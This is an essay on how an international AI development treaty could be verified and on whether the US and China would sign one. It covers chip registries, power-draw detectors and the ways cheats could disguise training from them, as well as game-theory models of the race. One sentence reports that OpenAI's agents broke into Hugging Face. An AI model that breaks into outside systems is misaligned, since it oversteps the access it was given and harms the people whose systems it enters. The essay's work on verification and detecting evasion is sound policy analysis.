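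*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists dozens of possible checks and rates how feasible each one is. (Scher is also the lead author of MIRI's draft.) A "high" rating means Scher and Thiergart know of no major technical hurdle. "Medium" means fewer than 200 experts could probably develop the missing technology in a year. The ratings assume governments are as determined as the United States was after the September 11 attacks. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions "very optimistic" and have low confidence in most of the ratings. A clever cheat might still get past a check rated "high", because the rating covers only whether engineers could set it up.

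| Check | What it measures | Who would do it | Rating and time to set up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Each chip's identity, owner and location | An international registry, with inspectors at factories | High, under 1 year |
| Inspecting declared sites | The chips present, and what enters or leaves | International inspectors with cameras | High, under 2 years |
| Confirming what chips do | Network traffic, power use, or repeated samples of the work | Inspectors, or secure devices beside the chips | High or medium, from under 1 year to 5 years |
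| Finding undeclared sites | Buildings, cooling equipment, heat and power demand | Mostly national intelligence agencies | High, under 1 year for satellites |
| Questioning people | What engineers and officials know | Intelligence agencies and international interviewers | High, under 1 year |

### Counting chips from factory to data centre

Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so new chips are fairly easy to track. Only three companies make the fast memory these chips need, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and confirm that it arrived at a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work for the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, expect this to work for now because no country could build a secret factory for such chips.

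The chips already in use are a bigger problem, because nobody has kept a central register of them. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, but that would still leave about a million, enough for a thousand secret sites with a thousand chips each. Inspectors could also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. But if no new chips reached the secret sites, the hidden ones would wear out and become outdated, so this weakness would be worst in the treaty's first years.

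A server could also help to verify a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within five milliseconds can't be more than 750 kilometres away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, but a government that extracted the key could leave a small device at the declared address to reply while the chip was used elsewhere. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional location software of this kind. A system that could resist tampering by a government that has the chip would be much harder to build, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough.

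### Inspecting declared sites

Inspectors at a declared data centre would compare a random sample of chips with the registry, install cameras and watch the gates. Arms control has used similar methods for decades. From 1988 to 2009, for example, American inspectors monitored what left a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia. No treaty yet gives foreign inspectors such access to AI data centres, but the equipment they would need already exists.

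A site's electricity use is another check on the chip count, because undeclared chips would draw extra power. This check works poorly where old and new chips share a building, since they use different amounts of power for the same work. Ordinary serial numbers are also easy to copy, so chips would need identifiers that are harder to forge.

A chip shutdown is the simplest thing for inspectors to confirm. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the last resort if other checks leave doubts, but it would also stop the ordinary uses of AI that the treaty is supposed to allow. If the chips stay on, counting them doesn't show what they are computing.

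### What the declared chips are doing

Training a model and answering users' questions use the same basic arithmetic, so inspectors need indirect evidence to tell them apart. One difference is that chips training a large model together must constantly exchange corrections to its weights over the network, while chips answering questions mostly send out short pieces of text. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. They could check the cables and cameras without seeing any code.

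This would stop a very large training run but not a small one. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40 percent of that in practice, a single group of 128 would take about 62 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, but only seven and a half months to perform 10²⁴, the draft's ceiling.

Inspectors could also re-run short segments of a training run and check whether they got the same result. To make this possible, the developer would keep a detailed record of each run, including the data, the settings and copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. Because the record contains the developer's most valuable secrets, the checks would have to happen in a data centre that both countries trusted not to leak them. Scher and Thiergart rate the method "medium" and expect it to take one to five years.

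With checks like these, a data centre can account for its computing time and show that too little is left unexplained for a violation. With a low ceiling, even a small unexplained share matters. Suppose inspectors can explain 95 percent of the work at a site with 10,000 chips. The other 5 percent equals the work of 500 chips, which could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in 58 days. Honest developers also leave gaps in their accounts. They often have chips repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared as 10²⁵ operations might have used 50 percent more.

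A chip's electricity use is a third source of evidence. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of its work. He trained a detector only on permitted work, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second samples of forbidden training, even when he disguised the training in any of five ways. It also caught all 188 bursts of training he scattered through ordinary use, typically within three seconds.

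The detector depends on an honest record of permitted work. Kimpson added 18 samples of training, about 90 seconds' worth, to the 340 samples that set its alarm threshold. The detector then missed every sample from one disguised run and raised no more alarms on permitted work than before. It still caught undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it only on that would have thought it was working.

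Kimpson used one chip and a small model, and his disguises did not adapt to the detector. He recorded one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would set off more than 270,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips before acting.

Measuring a whole site's power from outside would be less intrusive. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power demand rises and falls in a regular rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for this rhythm in simulated data and, with two power readings a second, detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs.

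The best disguise tested varied the amount of work in each cycle. It hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87 percent of the disguised runs. In small experiments, a developer using the disguise also needed about 2 to 3.7 times as much computation to get an equally good model. That would be a heavy burden for a company, but a government that expected a decisive advantage might accept it. Nobody has tested the detection method on a real data centre, and other machines with a similar rhythm would also trigger it.

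Power readings are a poorer guide to how much work a site does. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, point out that the energy cost of an operation depends on the voltage, the format of the numbers and even their values, all of which the operator controls. A cheat can therefore do the declared work cheaply and spend the saved energy on something else. Using measurements from Nvidia A100 chips, they found that in the worst case a power meter could not exclude hidden work equal to 116 percent of a machine's declared capacity. (The figure can exceed 100 because hidden work may use a faster number format.)

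With much more access, including the right to repeat declared work under known conditions, inspectors could reduce the share of work that can be hidden to 5.9 percent. On a site with 10,000 chips of the speed assumed above, that could still allow a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about three weeks, if all the hidden work went into it.

Secure devices could close some of these gaps. A small trusted processor would sit beside the AI chip in a sealed box, record what the chip did and block forbidden work. Opening the box would destroy the chip. Scher and Thiergart expect such devices to take two to five years to develop. Both countries would also have to be sure that neither had built a secret way around the processor.

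### Finding sites nobody has declared

A large data centre is hard to hide because it has to get rid of so much heat. A site with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs tall cooling towers or large water chillers, which look out of place beside the small building that houses the chips. One researcher's image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test set. It missed four smaller ones, the largest of which used 3.2 megawatts.

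The cooling equipment at a site with 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. Even excellent satellite images can't identify a site that looks like thousands of other buildings. Aircraft can take sharper pictures from better angles, but a country hiding a site can refuse to let them in.

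Electricity records could reveal a hidden data centre's unusually steady load. But hundreds of data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, and smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency miners also run day and night. Utilities would have to hand over the records, and a government could stay out of them by generating its own power. The reactors on some aircraft carriers could power a site with 100,000 chips, which needs about 130 megawatts. Vibration sensors can help confirm that an underground site is running, but they must be nearby, so they are little use for searching a whole country.

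Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that investigators could find most sites above 10,000 chips if nobody was trying to hide them. They can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips if a government tried to hide them, though the larger size would be difficult to conceal. Their analysis uses public evidence, so intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and Thiergart prefer to track the chips themselves, because inspectors can notice that a chip is missing even when nobody knows which building to search.

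### Interviews and whistleblowers

People may notice signs of cheating that no sensor can detect. Engineers know whether a project has an innocent purpose, accountants see unexplained purchases, and colleagues notice when several good researchers stop publishing at the same time. International interviewers could question researchers, and intelligence agencies could recruit sources and watch for unusual hiring. These methods exist today. In 2002, an Iranian opposition group publicly exposed the secret enrichment plant at Natanz.

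If each person who knows about a secret project has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one person reports it that year is 87 percent when 200 people know and 18 percent when 20 do. A government could protect its secret by keeping the project small, and AI agents that replace researchers would make this easier. It could also frighten everyone at once, and the individual chances would then no longer be independent.

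Whistleblowers need a safe way to make contact and somewhere to go afterwards. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who told a British newspaper about Israel's nuclear weapons in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. A treaty could require members to protect people who report violations, but a government breaking the treaty would be unlikely to honour that promise. Offers of asylum from other countries would be more credible. Interviews are least useful where the state can punish a witness's family, so they would probably reveal more about the United States than about China.

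### How large a secret training run could be

The number of chips at a site determines how easy the site is to find and how long its computation takes. The table uses the same assumptions as before: each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40 percent of capacity.

| Secret chips | Approximate power | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Could a government hide them? |
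|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 9.5 months | 79 years | Yes, in a container |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 29 days | 8 years | Probably, in an ordinary commercial building |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 3 days | 9.5 months | Perhaps, with deliberate concealment |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts or more | 7 hours | 29 days | With great difficulty |

So a government could exceed MIRI's ceiling in a month at a site that nobody would recognise from above. Counting chips would prevent this only if inspectors missed fewer than one in 20,000 of the world's 20.2 million chips, and no registry is likely to be that accurate.

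A secret run of 10²⁶ operations would be harder to hide. With 1,000 chips it would take about eight years, long enough for the chips to become obsolete and for someone to talk. With 100,000 chips it would take only a month, but the government would have to hide a power supply large enough for a small city. The low ceiling in MIRI's draft is useful mainly because larger runs are harder to hide. A government could exceed the ceiling unnoticed, but if dangerous models need far more computation than the ceiling allows, it would still be far from building a dangerous model.

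Distributed training makes a secret training run easier to hide. Groups of chips work separately for hundreds of steps and then combine their results over an ordinary internet connection, instead of exchanging corrections after every step. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights this way, on machines across three continents. The run took about 6 × 10²² operations, far fewer than a frontier model takes, but it suggests that a government could divide 100,000 chips among 100 buildings, none of which would stand out in satellite images.

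More buildings also mean more chances of discovery. If each had an independent 2 percent chance of being found, inspectors would have an 87 percent chance of finding at least one, and that building's network connections might lead them to the others. The government would still have to obtain 100,000 unregistered chips, about 0.5 percent of the world's stock, and inspectors checking a registry could plausibly notice that many missing. Distributed training therefore makes searching for buildings less effective, but has much less effect on counting chips.

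### How better algorithms use up the margin

Scher and Thiergart say that verification should make a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long. If a dangerous model needed 10²⁶ operations today, MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ would provide a similar hundredfold margin. Better training methods would gradually use it up. If they divide the computation needed for a given ability by r each year, the margin lasts

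log(100) / log(r)

years. Published estimates of r range from about 3 to 60.

| Yearly reduction in computation needed | How long a hundredfold margin lasts | Time 1,000 chips would need after two years, if they need 8 years today |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 10.6 months |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 80 days |
| 16 times | 1.7 years | 11 days |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 19 hours |

The lowest figure is close to a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues, who found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. Their 95 percent interval ran from 5 to 14 months, so even on their estimate the margin could last from under three years to nearly eight. The higher estimates are less certain because they rely on comparisons of released models, and developers often keep their training computation secret. Some of the measured gain may also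 come from better data or from training on stronger models' answers.

These rates all come from a period when thousands of researchers were free to run large experiments. Progress should be slower under a treaty that prevented this, but nobody knows how much slower. Some methods help mainly in very large training runs, so a small secret site might gain less from them than the table suggests.

The parties could keep their margin by lowering the ceiling each year. But after a hundredfold improvement, the ceiling would be 10²² operations. Even the sixteen chips that MIRI's draft leaves unregistered could perform that many within weeks, so the treaty would have to cover computers in ordinary offices and university departments. The draft's research ban is meant to prevent this.

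But research is the hardest thing to check. It needs no special building, and a discovery may be only a few lines of code. A researcher can test many ideas on a few chips, and work on a permitted medical model may also improve general models. Inspectors could read publications and question researchers, but a state laboratory that kept a discovery secret would leave almost no physical trace until it used the discovery in a large training run. If someone published the discovery, every potential cheat would have it, and no government could take it back.

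The parties could respond to such a leak by tightening the limits on chips, or by deleting the strongest permitted models so that a cheater would have to start from a weaker one. Both would heavily burden states that had complied with the treaty. Deletion would also fail if someone had already copied the weights.

### Breakout time

A government's breakout time is how long it would need to build a forbidden system after deciding to break the treaty. It depends on how many chips the government has, which training methods it knows and how good its existing models are. The last steps could go much faster than expected, because an AI just short of the treaty's limit may help researchers build the next one, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb doesn't help anyone enrich the other half. Supporters of limits based on breakout time therefore want an estimated breakout time of two to three years,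 so that at least one year would remain if the estimate was badly wrong.

A treaty can stop a violation only if

time to detect it + time to agree on it + time to respond < breakout time.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows how long it can take to get from suspicion to sanctions, even with fixed deadlines. Inspectors could wait up to 24 days to enter a suspicious site. Governments then had 35 days to settle a dispute, and UN sanctions could return 30 days after a complaint to the Security Council, for a total of 89 days. Without such deadlines, the process can take far longer. More than four years passed between the exposure of Iran's Natanz nuclear site in August 2002 and the first UN sanctions in December 2006.

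Suppose a government trains a model with 10²⁶ operations on 10,000 secret chips, which takes nine and a half months. If intelligence agencies notice after six months and the other parties then need 89 days before they can act, they have less than three weeks left to stop the run. If training methods have meanwhile become three times as efficient, the run takes only 96 days and ends before anyone notices. Inspectors would have more time if they detected the government obtaining and installing the chips before the run. But a government might have hidden a cluster before it joined the treaty.

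A government could also cheat openly by expelling the inspectors and using 100,000 declared chips to train the forbidden model. The other parties would know the same day, but the run could end in 29 days, one day before sanctions would return under the Iran procedure. Even perfect detection would not help much, so the parties would need to have agreed on a response beforehand or made the chips difficult to seize. They could, for example, spread the chips over several countries or fit them with devices that disable them unless a licence is regularly renewed.

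Koopmanschap and Barten rely on being able to cut off power at a monitored site, but they don't say who would respond to a violation or how. This is a serious gap because the government that controls the territory could turn the power back on. MIRI's draft adds to the delay by giving the accused country a veto if it is the United States or China.

With today's methods, inspectors would have a good chance of catching a very large secret run in time, but a poor chance of catching one slightly above MIRI's ceiling. Those small violations would be tolerable as long as dangerous models needed much more computation. The treaty would become unreliable once a few thousand chips were enough to train such a model, which better algorithms could make possible within a few years.

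### Building the checks before the agreement

Governments can start working on verification before there is a treaty. Scher and Thiergart argue that strong verification methods could help bring about an agreement, and that most of the methods they describe still need years of development. They recommend starting early on secure processors, data centres that rival countries can trust, and systems for tracking chips. Governments could also use much of this at home, for example to enforce their own rules on AI companies or to catch smugglers.

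Monitoring of nuclear tests is an encouraging precedent. An international group of scientists began work on a shared seismic network in 1976, twenty years before governments opened the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty for signature. By the 1990s, negotiators could discuss how the network had already performed in trials. The treaty has still not taken effect, but its monitoring stations detected all six North Korean nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

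AI verification is harder to prepare in this way because the technology changes quickly. Limiting network connections and checking for the power patterns of today's chips might be useless against a new way of training. Scher and Thiergart expect re-running computations, secure processors and inspectors who can read the code to stay relevant for longer. Publishing a detector also lets cheats practise evading it, so engineers would have to keep testing it against people trying to fool it.

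A joint American and Chinese trial could begin at one data centre in each country, with old chips and a model that contains no secrets. The trial could show how often the meters gave false alarms, whether operators could fool them, and what else the inspectors learned. Each government could start its own register of chips sooner, since every year without one adds millions of chips that inspectors would later have to find.

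## Would the United States and China sign, when each fears the other's lead?

A rival's decisive advantage is one of the six threats that a treaty might prevent, but fear of it is the main reason a government might refuse to sign one. If the United States and China both stayed below a limit on training, neither could use advanced AI to disarm or coerce the other. But a government that kept to the limit while its rival secretly broke it could end up worse off than with no treaty.

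### RAND's model of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race as a game between two countries. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one, and accelerating takes resources away from reducing risk. Neither knows the other's choice when it makes its own, and exactly one of them then develops AGI.

The first country to develop advanced AI receives A, the total economic, military and political benefit. The other receives a smaller benefit, B, from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, the expected harm from a catastrophe such as loss of control, new weapons of mass destruction or a war between great powers.

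A country gains by accelerating if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left-hand side is the increase in its chance of being first, multiplied by how much better first place is than second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25 percent, so the left-hand side is 20. If c is 10, the expected payoffs are as follows, with the American payoff first in each pair.

| | China keeps to the baseline | China accelerates |
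|---|---|---|
| **US keeps to the baseline** | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| **US accelerates** | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 70 by racing and 60 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 50 by racing and 30 by holding back. So it races either way, and so does China. Both end up with 50, when they could have had 60 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which two mathematicians at RAND devised in 1950. A promise to hold back doesn't change the outcome, because each side would do better by breaking it.

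### What changes when both sides fear a disaster

The expected loss from racing, c, depends on how much governments think racing raises the probability of a disaster. If they count a disaster as a loss of 1,000, a c of 10 means they believe racing adds one percentage point to that probability. If new evidence persuaded both governments that it adds three points, c would rise to 30.

| | China keeps to the baseline | China accelerates |
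|---|---|---|
| **US keeps to the baseline** | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| **US accelerates** | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

Now neither country gains by racing while the other holds back, since it would get 50 instead of 60. But a race would be hard to stop once it began, because a country that slowed down alone would get 10 instead of 30. Its rival's haste would expose it to the disaster anyway. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. It is stable for both countries to hold back or for both to race, and the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

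The game changes when c passes 20, which in this example happens when the estimated risk added by racing rises from just under two percentage points to just over two. Both governments' estimates have to pass that threshold. If Washington believed racing added three points and Beijing believed it added only one, China would race whatever the United States did, and the United States would then do better to race too. Evidence that convinces only one government therefore doesn't help much, which is a good reason for the two to study dangerous models together.

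With these numbers, even a frightened government should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 20/c. That threshold is 67 percent when c is 30 and 20 percent when c is 100. Inspections can give each government some of the confidence it needs. When c is below 20, however, even certainty that the rival will hold back is not enough, and inspections would have to be backed by penalties large enough to deter cheating.

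The model may be too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats a race between two countries as no more dangerous than one country racing alone. In reality, two rushed projects can each lose control of a system. If the second racer raised the shared loss from 30 to more than 50, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced. Abraham and colleagues mention that a change of this kind would alter the game, but they don't work out the result.

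### Choosing again every year

Governments can also change their minds, so in a longer version of the model, both countries choose again in every round until one develops AGI. In the meantime, they benefit from ordinary AI progress. Each can threaten to race from then on if the other breaks the agreement.

This threat works best while AGI seems far away. If c is 10 again, both countries would race if they chose only once. In each round without AGI, each country gets 5 if both hold back and 4 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 7. If there is a 10 percent chance that someone develops AGI in any given round, keeping the bargain is worth 105 in total and breaking it is worth about 91. If the chance is 50 percent, keeping it is worth 65 and breaking it is worth 65.5, because a country that cheats has a good chance of winning before the punishment matters.

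The two governments are therefore most likely to agree early, when they have the least evidence that the danger is real. Later warnings could raise c, but they would also be evidence that the prize was close. The threat works only if each country can see what the other is doing, so a government that expected to cheat unnoticed would ignore it.

Abraham and colleagues list other simplifications: their two countries are equally matched, have the same information and agree about the risks. The real race also involves companies and other states. Since nobody can measure A, B or c, the result is best read as showing which beliefs would have to change.

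### A promise not to use the lead

The leading country could try to end the race by promising to share the benefits of AGI. If the first country to build it gave the other half the total benefit, both would expect 60 and neither would have a reason to hurry. But a country that already had AGI could break its promise and keep the full 100, and its rival knows this beforehand.

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon explained it in a 1995 article, "Rationalist Explanations for War". A state whose power is growing may sincerely promise to act moderately later, but nothing will force it to keep the promise once it is stronger. A weakening rival may then prefer to fight now, even though a peaceful bargain would leave both better off.

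Inspectors can't solve this, because counting the chips a country is using today doesn't tell them who will lead it in five years or what those leaders will want. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. Ukraine had never had full control of those weapons, so it may have given up less than people sometimes suppose, but the promise didn't restrain Russia once its leaders wanted to break it.

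China, which is behind, also can't easily convince the United States that it wouldn't use a pause to improve its chips and then race from a better position. An American president who signed would be giving up a lead in the hope that China would show restraint later.

The best remedies don't rely on promises about the future. The two countries could split the chips for any approved large project between their territories, so that neither could continue alone. They could also share the benefits in small steps, with each step depending on the last. Survivable nuclear weapons help too, because a country that can retaliate doesn't have to trust a stronger rival not to attack it. But those weapons would not protect it from economic dominance, which a government might fear nearly as much.

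### How much would being first be worth?

The temptation to race also depends on A − B, the gap between first and second place. If B were 70 instead of 20, the left-hand side of the formula would fall from 20 to 7.5, and racing against a cautious rival would no longer be worthwhile, even with c as low as 10. Persuading leaders that second place would be tolerable can therefore help a treaty as much as persuading them that racing is dangerous.

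CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, which matters for arms control. If armies and companies need years to make good use of AGI, the second country has time to catch up. Copying also helps it, since open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by only a few months. CNAS also doubts that China is in the same race, because it finds that AGI is a rising priority for Beijing but not the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley, and may never become one. Abraham and colleagues note similar evidence that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models.

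Leaders may not find this reassuring enough, because a small chance of dominance can outweigh a large chance that the lead would hardly matter. Suppose a president sees a 90 percent chance that CNAS is right and first place is worth only 20 more than second, and a 10 percent chance that first place brings a decisive advantage worth 1,000. The average gap is then 118, and with x at 25 percent the temptation to race is 29.5, which is higher than in the original example.

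CNAS's advice is similarly cautious. It recommends talks with China that cover the possible emergence of AGI, but it also tells Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, and to rehearse how it might stop China from developing it. These precautions are sensible for a country that isn't sure it would be safe if it fell behind, but a Chinese planner who read them would probably conclude that any lead China gained would be in danger.

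Two other RAND researchers, Michael Chase and William Marcellino, wrote a paper in August 2025 about American and Chinese incentives on each of Mitre's five problems. Abraham and colleagues cite it for the point that states, companies and researchers are running several overlapping races, each with its own incentives. Judging roughly from the threats examined so far, American and Chinese interests mostly align on terrorists with biological weapons and on AI that nobody controls, because neither country gains from the other's disaster. They conflict over military and economic superiority, where one side's gain is largely the other's loss. Both countries want to avoid a war caused by the race, but each may hope that fear will make the other back down.

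A treaty could cover only the areas where the two countries agree if those were separate from the areas where they compete. That is nearly true of DNA screening, but not of the most advanced models. The same training run that produces a system capable of escaping control also produces the one that might run an army or a laboratory, so limiting the shared danger also limits the competition.

### What the two governments have accepted

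The first formal talks between the two governments on AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, went badly. American officials raised China's misuse of the technology, and Chinese officials protested against American restrictions. No second round followed while Biden was in office.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to arrange further talks. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former officials saw such talks as a way to learn about China's progress, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a fair argument for American participation, but it also gives Beijing a reason to disclose little.

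The first session took place in the United States on 20 September, during trade negotiations led by Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Bessent said afterwards that he wanted the two sides to agree on the main risks, including runaway agents and non-state groups, according to 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

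Later that week Trump and Xi met in Washington and made the talks formal. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which describes a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* shows that China's foreign ministry used almost the same words, but wrote "AI" where the White House wrote "SI", for "super intelligence". These passages do not limit what either country may build.

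In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He did not propose that either government block the release of a model that failed its tests.

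Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination against the safety risks of AI and said that it must always stay under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In its official account, China promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no breakthrough. Their understanding about human involvement in military decisions doesn't restrict AI development.

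It is unclear whether the officials have held a second session of their dialogue. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session as planned for that month. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gives the date as 27 November.

| Subject | What the governments have said | Would it limit development? |
|---|---|---|
| Talking | Both agreed to a regular dialogue, which first met in September | No |
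| Warning | Both agreed to set up a channel for serious incidents | No |
| Testing | Bessent expects them to exchange methods | No, unless a failed test can stop a release |
| Military use | Bessent says both leaders want humans involved in decisions | No, it concerns use |
| Training, chips and research | No joint commitment | Yes |

Some of the first four could still help bring about the last. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposes that the two sides define a major risk and a serious loss of control, and decide which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. Gilad Abiri's commentary in Caixin goes further, suggesting that they discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A shared duty to test would come much closer to a limit than an exchange of methods would.

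Testing may be the most useful subject for a future treaty. If American and Chinese scientists ran the same tests and saw the same dangerous behaviour, both governments might raise their estimates of c together. Neither would have to reveal its best model, because older ones could show many of the same problems.

### Washington's reasons

Trump's main stated reason for refusing limits is the United States' lead in AI. After the September summit, he said that the country was not going to be "putting on brakes" and that others wanted to stop its progress because it was ahead. He put the lead over China at a year or more and saw no reason to share the technology while that lead lasted, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

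Bessent presents America's lead as a defence. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026) reports an interview in which he called American laboratories "our shield against SI" and argued that they had to stay ahead through innovation, the best chips and sensible policy. This is persuasive for cyberattacks, since a company with the strongest model can find and repair flaws before attackers do. It is much weaker for loss of control, where the danger may come from the laboratory itself, as in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

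Bessent blamed OpenAI's managers for that incident and said AI companies could slow down whenever they liked. In principle they could, but a company that slows down alone faces the same problem as a country in RAND's model. It gives up its chance of being first, while its competitors go on creating most of the risk.

The administration doesn't reject every rule. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Trump said he and Xi both want regulations. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he also opposed "any form of globalist regulation" at the summit in Shenzhen. The two statements are consistent if he means modest safety rules that each country writes for itself, which are probably the most this administration would accept. Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026) quotes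 him as saying that "whoever wins SI wins", a belief that makes A − B about as large as it can be.

The size of the lead could help or hinder an agreement. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence makes him more willing to talk, but considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, stresses that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that September's modest results may be near the limit of what the relationship allows.

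### Beijing's reasons

China's leaders talk about safety and control more readily than Trump does. The foreign ministry has called the new dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). In 2025 Xi proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation to set rules and make AI a public good. Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* notes that the United States has rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies. In a large organisation, China could expect support from many poorer countries that want access to the technology.

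China does not offer to limit its own training runs in any of these statements. It objects most strongly to the limits it already faces. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rule. The best American chip that China may buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, which The Straits Times describes as second-tier. The only limits on AI development between the two countries are therefore those the United States imposes on China.

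Bessent and Trump see the chip rules as a way to keep the lead. In the model, the rules would lower China's chance of being first, but they make it harder for Beijing to believe that an American proposal for mutual limits is about safety. Washington could offer to relax some of the rules in return for inspections, but if the agreement then collapsed, it would have helped its rival.

Whether China would gain from a treaty depends on where negotiators set the limit. A freeze at each country's present level would preserve the American lead. MIRI's ceiling, which is far below what both countries' best companies already use, would remove much of that lead, so it might suit Beijing better than Washington. A register of chips could expose any that Chinese companies had obtained in breach of American rules, so an honest count might require an amnesty for those chips.

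The talks are also tied to trade. The same two officials lead both, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. This gives the dialogue senior attention and lets negotiators exchange concessions on AI for concessions on other issues. But a quarrel over chips or minerals could end the talks, much as China's promise to stop stealing trade secrets broke down while trade relations were worsening.

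### Calls for limits from companies and Congress

Some of the people closest to the technology, including the AI company employees who signed the July 2026 letter about automated research, want their own government to slow it down. Governments that believe the letter may conclude that racing is more dangerous than they thought, but also that whoever keeps going may soon have an enormous advantage. A warning like this is more likely to help if both governments hear it and have a way to act on it together.

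Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, has moved in the same direction. In 2025 he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which was sceptical of a moratorium. On 22 November 2026 he wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, and that researchers would have to leave their default path. He didn't call for a treaty. Pachocki's proposal for common limits is more concrete. Amodei still opposes a pause.

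Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, responded to Wang's essay by calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, saying this could not wait until 2027. Congress could pass such a law without China's consent. But if MIRI is right that a Chinese company would catch up within about six months, a pause by the United States alone would give negotiators very little time. A law that took effect only when China accepted similar limits would avoid this problem and show Beijing what it could get in return.

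A treaty would be harder to approve than a law, since it needs two thirds of the Senate. A president can make an agreement without the Senate, but his successor can abandon it just as easily, as Trump did in 2018 with Barack Obama's nuclear deal with Iran. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* points out that Trump has two years left in office. Most pauses that researchers have proposed would last much longer, so China would need some assurance that the next president would keep the agreement.

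## Could threats of sabotage or attack take the place of a treaty?

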